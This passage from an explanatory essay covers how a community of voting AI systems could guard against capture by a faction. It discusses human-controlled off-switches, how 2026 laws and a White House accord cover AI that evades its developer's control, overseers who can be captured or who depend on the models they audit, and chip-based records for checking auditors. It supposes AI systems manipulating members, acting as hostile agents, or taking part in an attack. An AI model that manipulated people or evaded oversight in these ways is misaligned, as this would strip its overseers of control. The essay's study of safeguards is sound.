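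For military systems, Forethought suggests a human-controlled off-switch that works without any decision by the AI model. A community could install one in its data centre. It would help against a hostile A, but using it, like using the human veto, should require several people from different groups to agree.

### The law in late 2026

No major AI law was written for a community in which AI systems vote. Ricaud and Galushko point out that existing frameworks, including the European Union's AI Act, set boundaries for AI systems but don't cover how a group of systems might govern itself. Some of the rules in these frameworks could still limit a faction.

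California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, and it protects employees who warn about such risks. It defines catastrophic risks by the deaths, injuries or property damage they could cause, for instance through weapons, cyberattacks or a model that evades its developer's control. This covers parts of the hostile-AI scenario. But a faction that uses an obedient system to win votes might never cause such a catastrophe, so the law might not protect an employee who reported it.

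The EU's AI Act comes closer to the faction scenario in one respect, because it prohibits some harmful forms of manipulation and treats AI systems meant to influence elections or referendums as high-risk. But these provisions concern public votes, not decisions within a private community of AI systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the duties for high-risk systems now begin only in December 2027 and August 2028.

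In the United States, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). These measures resemble some of Forethought's, and they could make it harder for an executive to secretly misuse a company's AI. But the accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump also said he would choose the person who oversees it. Forethought counts heads of state among the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup, so an overseer chosen by a president is a weak safeguard against a coup by that president.

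The law deals with accidents and misuse much more than with capture by a faction, so a community that wants protection from capture has to write most of that protection into its own rules and contracts.

### Overseers who are captured themselves

Every safeguard creates another person or body that a faction could bribe, threaten or replace. If the auditor can expel members, a faction needs to control only the auditor to expel its opponents. Overseers can also lose their independence by relying on the systems they oversee. METR's investigators, for example, relied on one of the models behind the attack on Hugging Face to read most of the evidence. A community's auditors might likewise need A's help to understand A.

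Tomašev and colleagues propose several independent overseers, each with authority to investigate and intervene. This makes it harder for a faction to hide something, because it has to capture all of them. One overseer should be enough to publish findings, but several should have to agree on a penalty, as with investigations and expulsions among members. The overseers would also need separate funding and separate sources of information, or they might all make the same mistake.

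A leader could abolish the overseers, but Forethought argues that some safeguards are hard for one party to remove. A government can't rewrite its contract with an AI company alone. Other powerful people would lose out if a company stopped sharing information, so they have a reason to resist. Safeguards that impose little burden are also harder to attack as inefficient. These arguments are convincing while the other parties still have power. If A's owner already controls the servers and A no longer needs anyone's consent, B would have a good legal case over a broken contract but perhaps no other recourse.

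Overseers are also less tempting to capture if others can check their work. Chandra and colleagues distinguish between facts that a chip can confirm, such as which model ran and how much computing power it used, and judgements about whether the model did harm. Anyone with the chip's records can prove that an auditor lied about the facts, but those records can't show whether A's advice to D was honest or manipulative. For such judgements, Chandra and colleagues propose a period in which anyone affected can challenge the finding, followed by an appeal to a slower and more trusted body. A faction could still capture that body, but it would have to do so before the case arrived and then defend the ruling in public.
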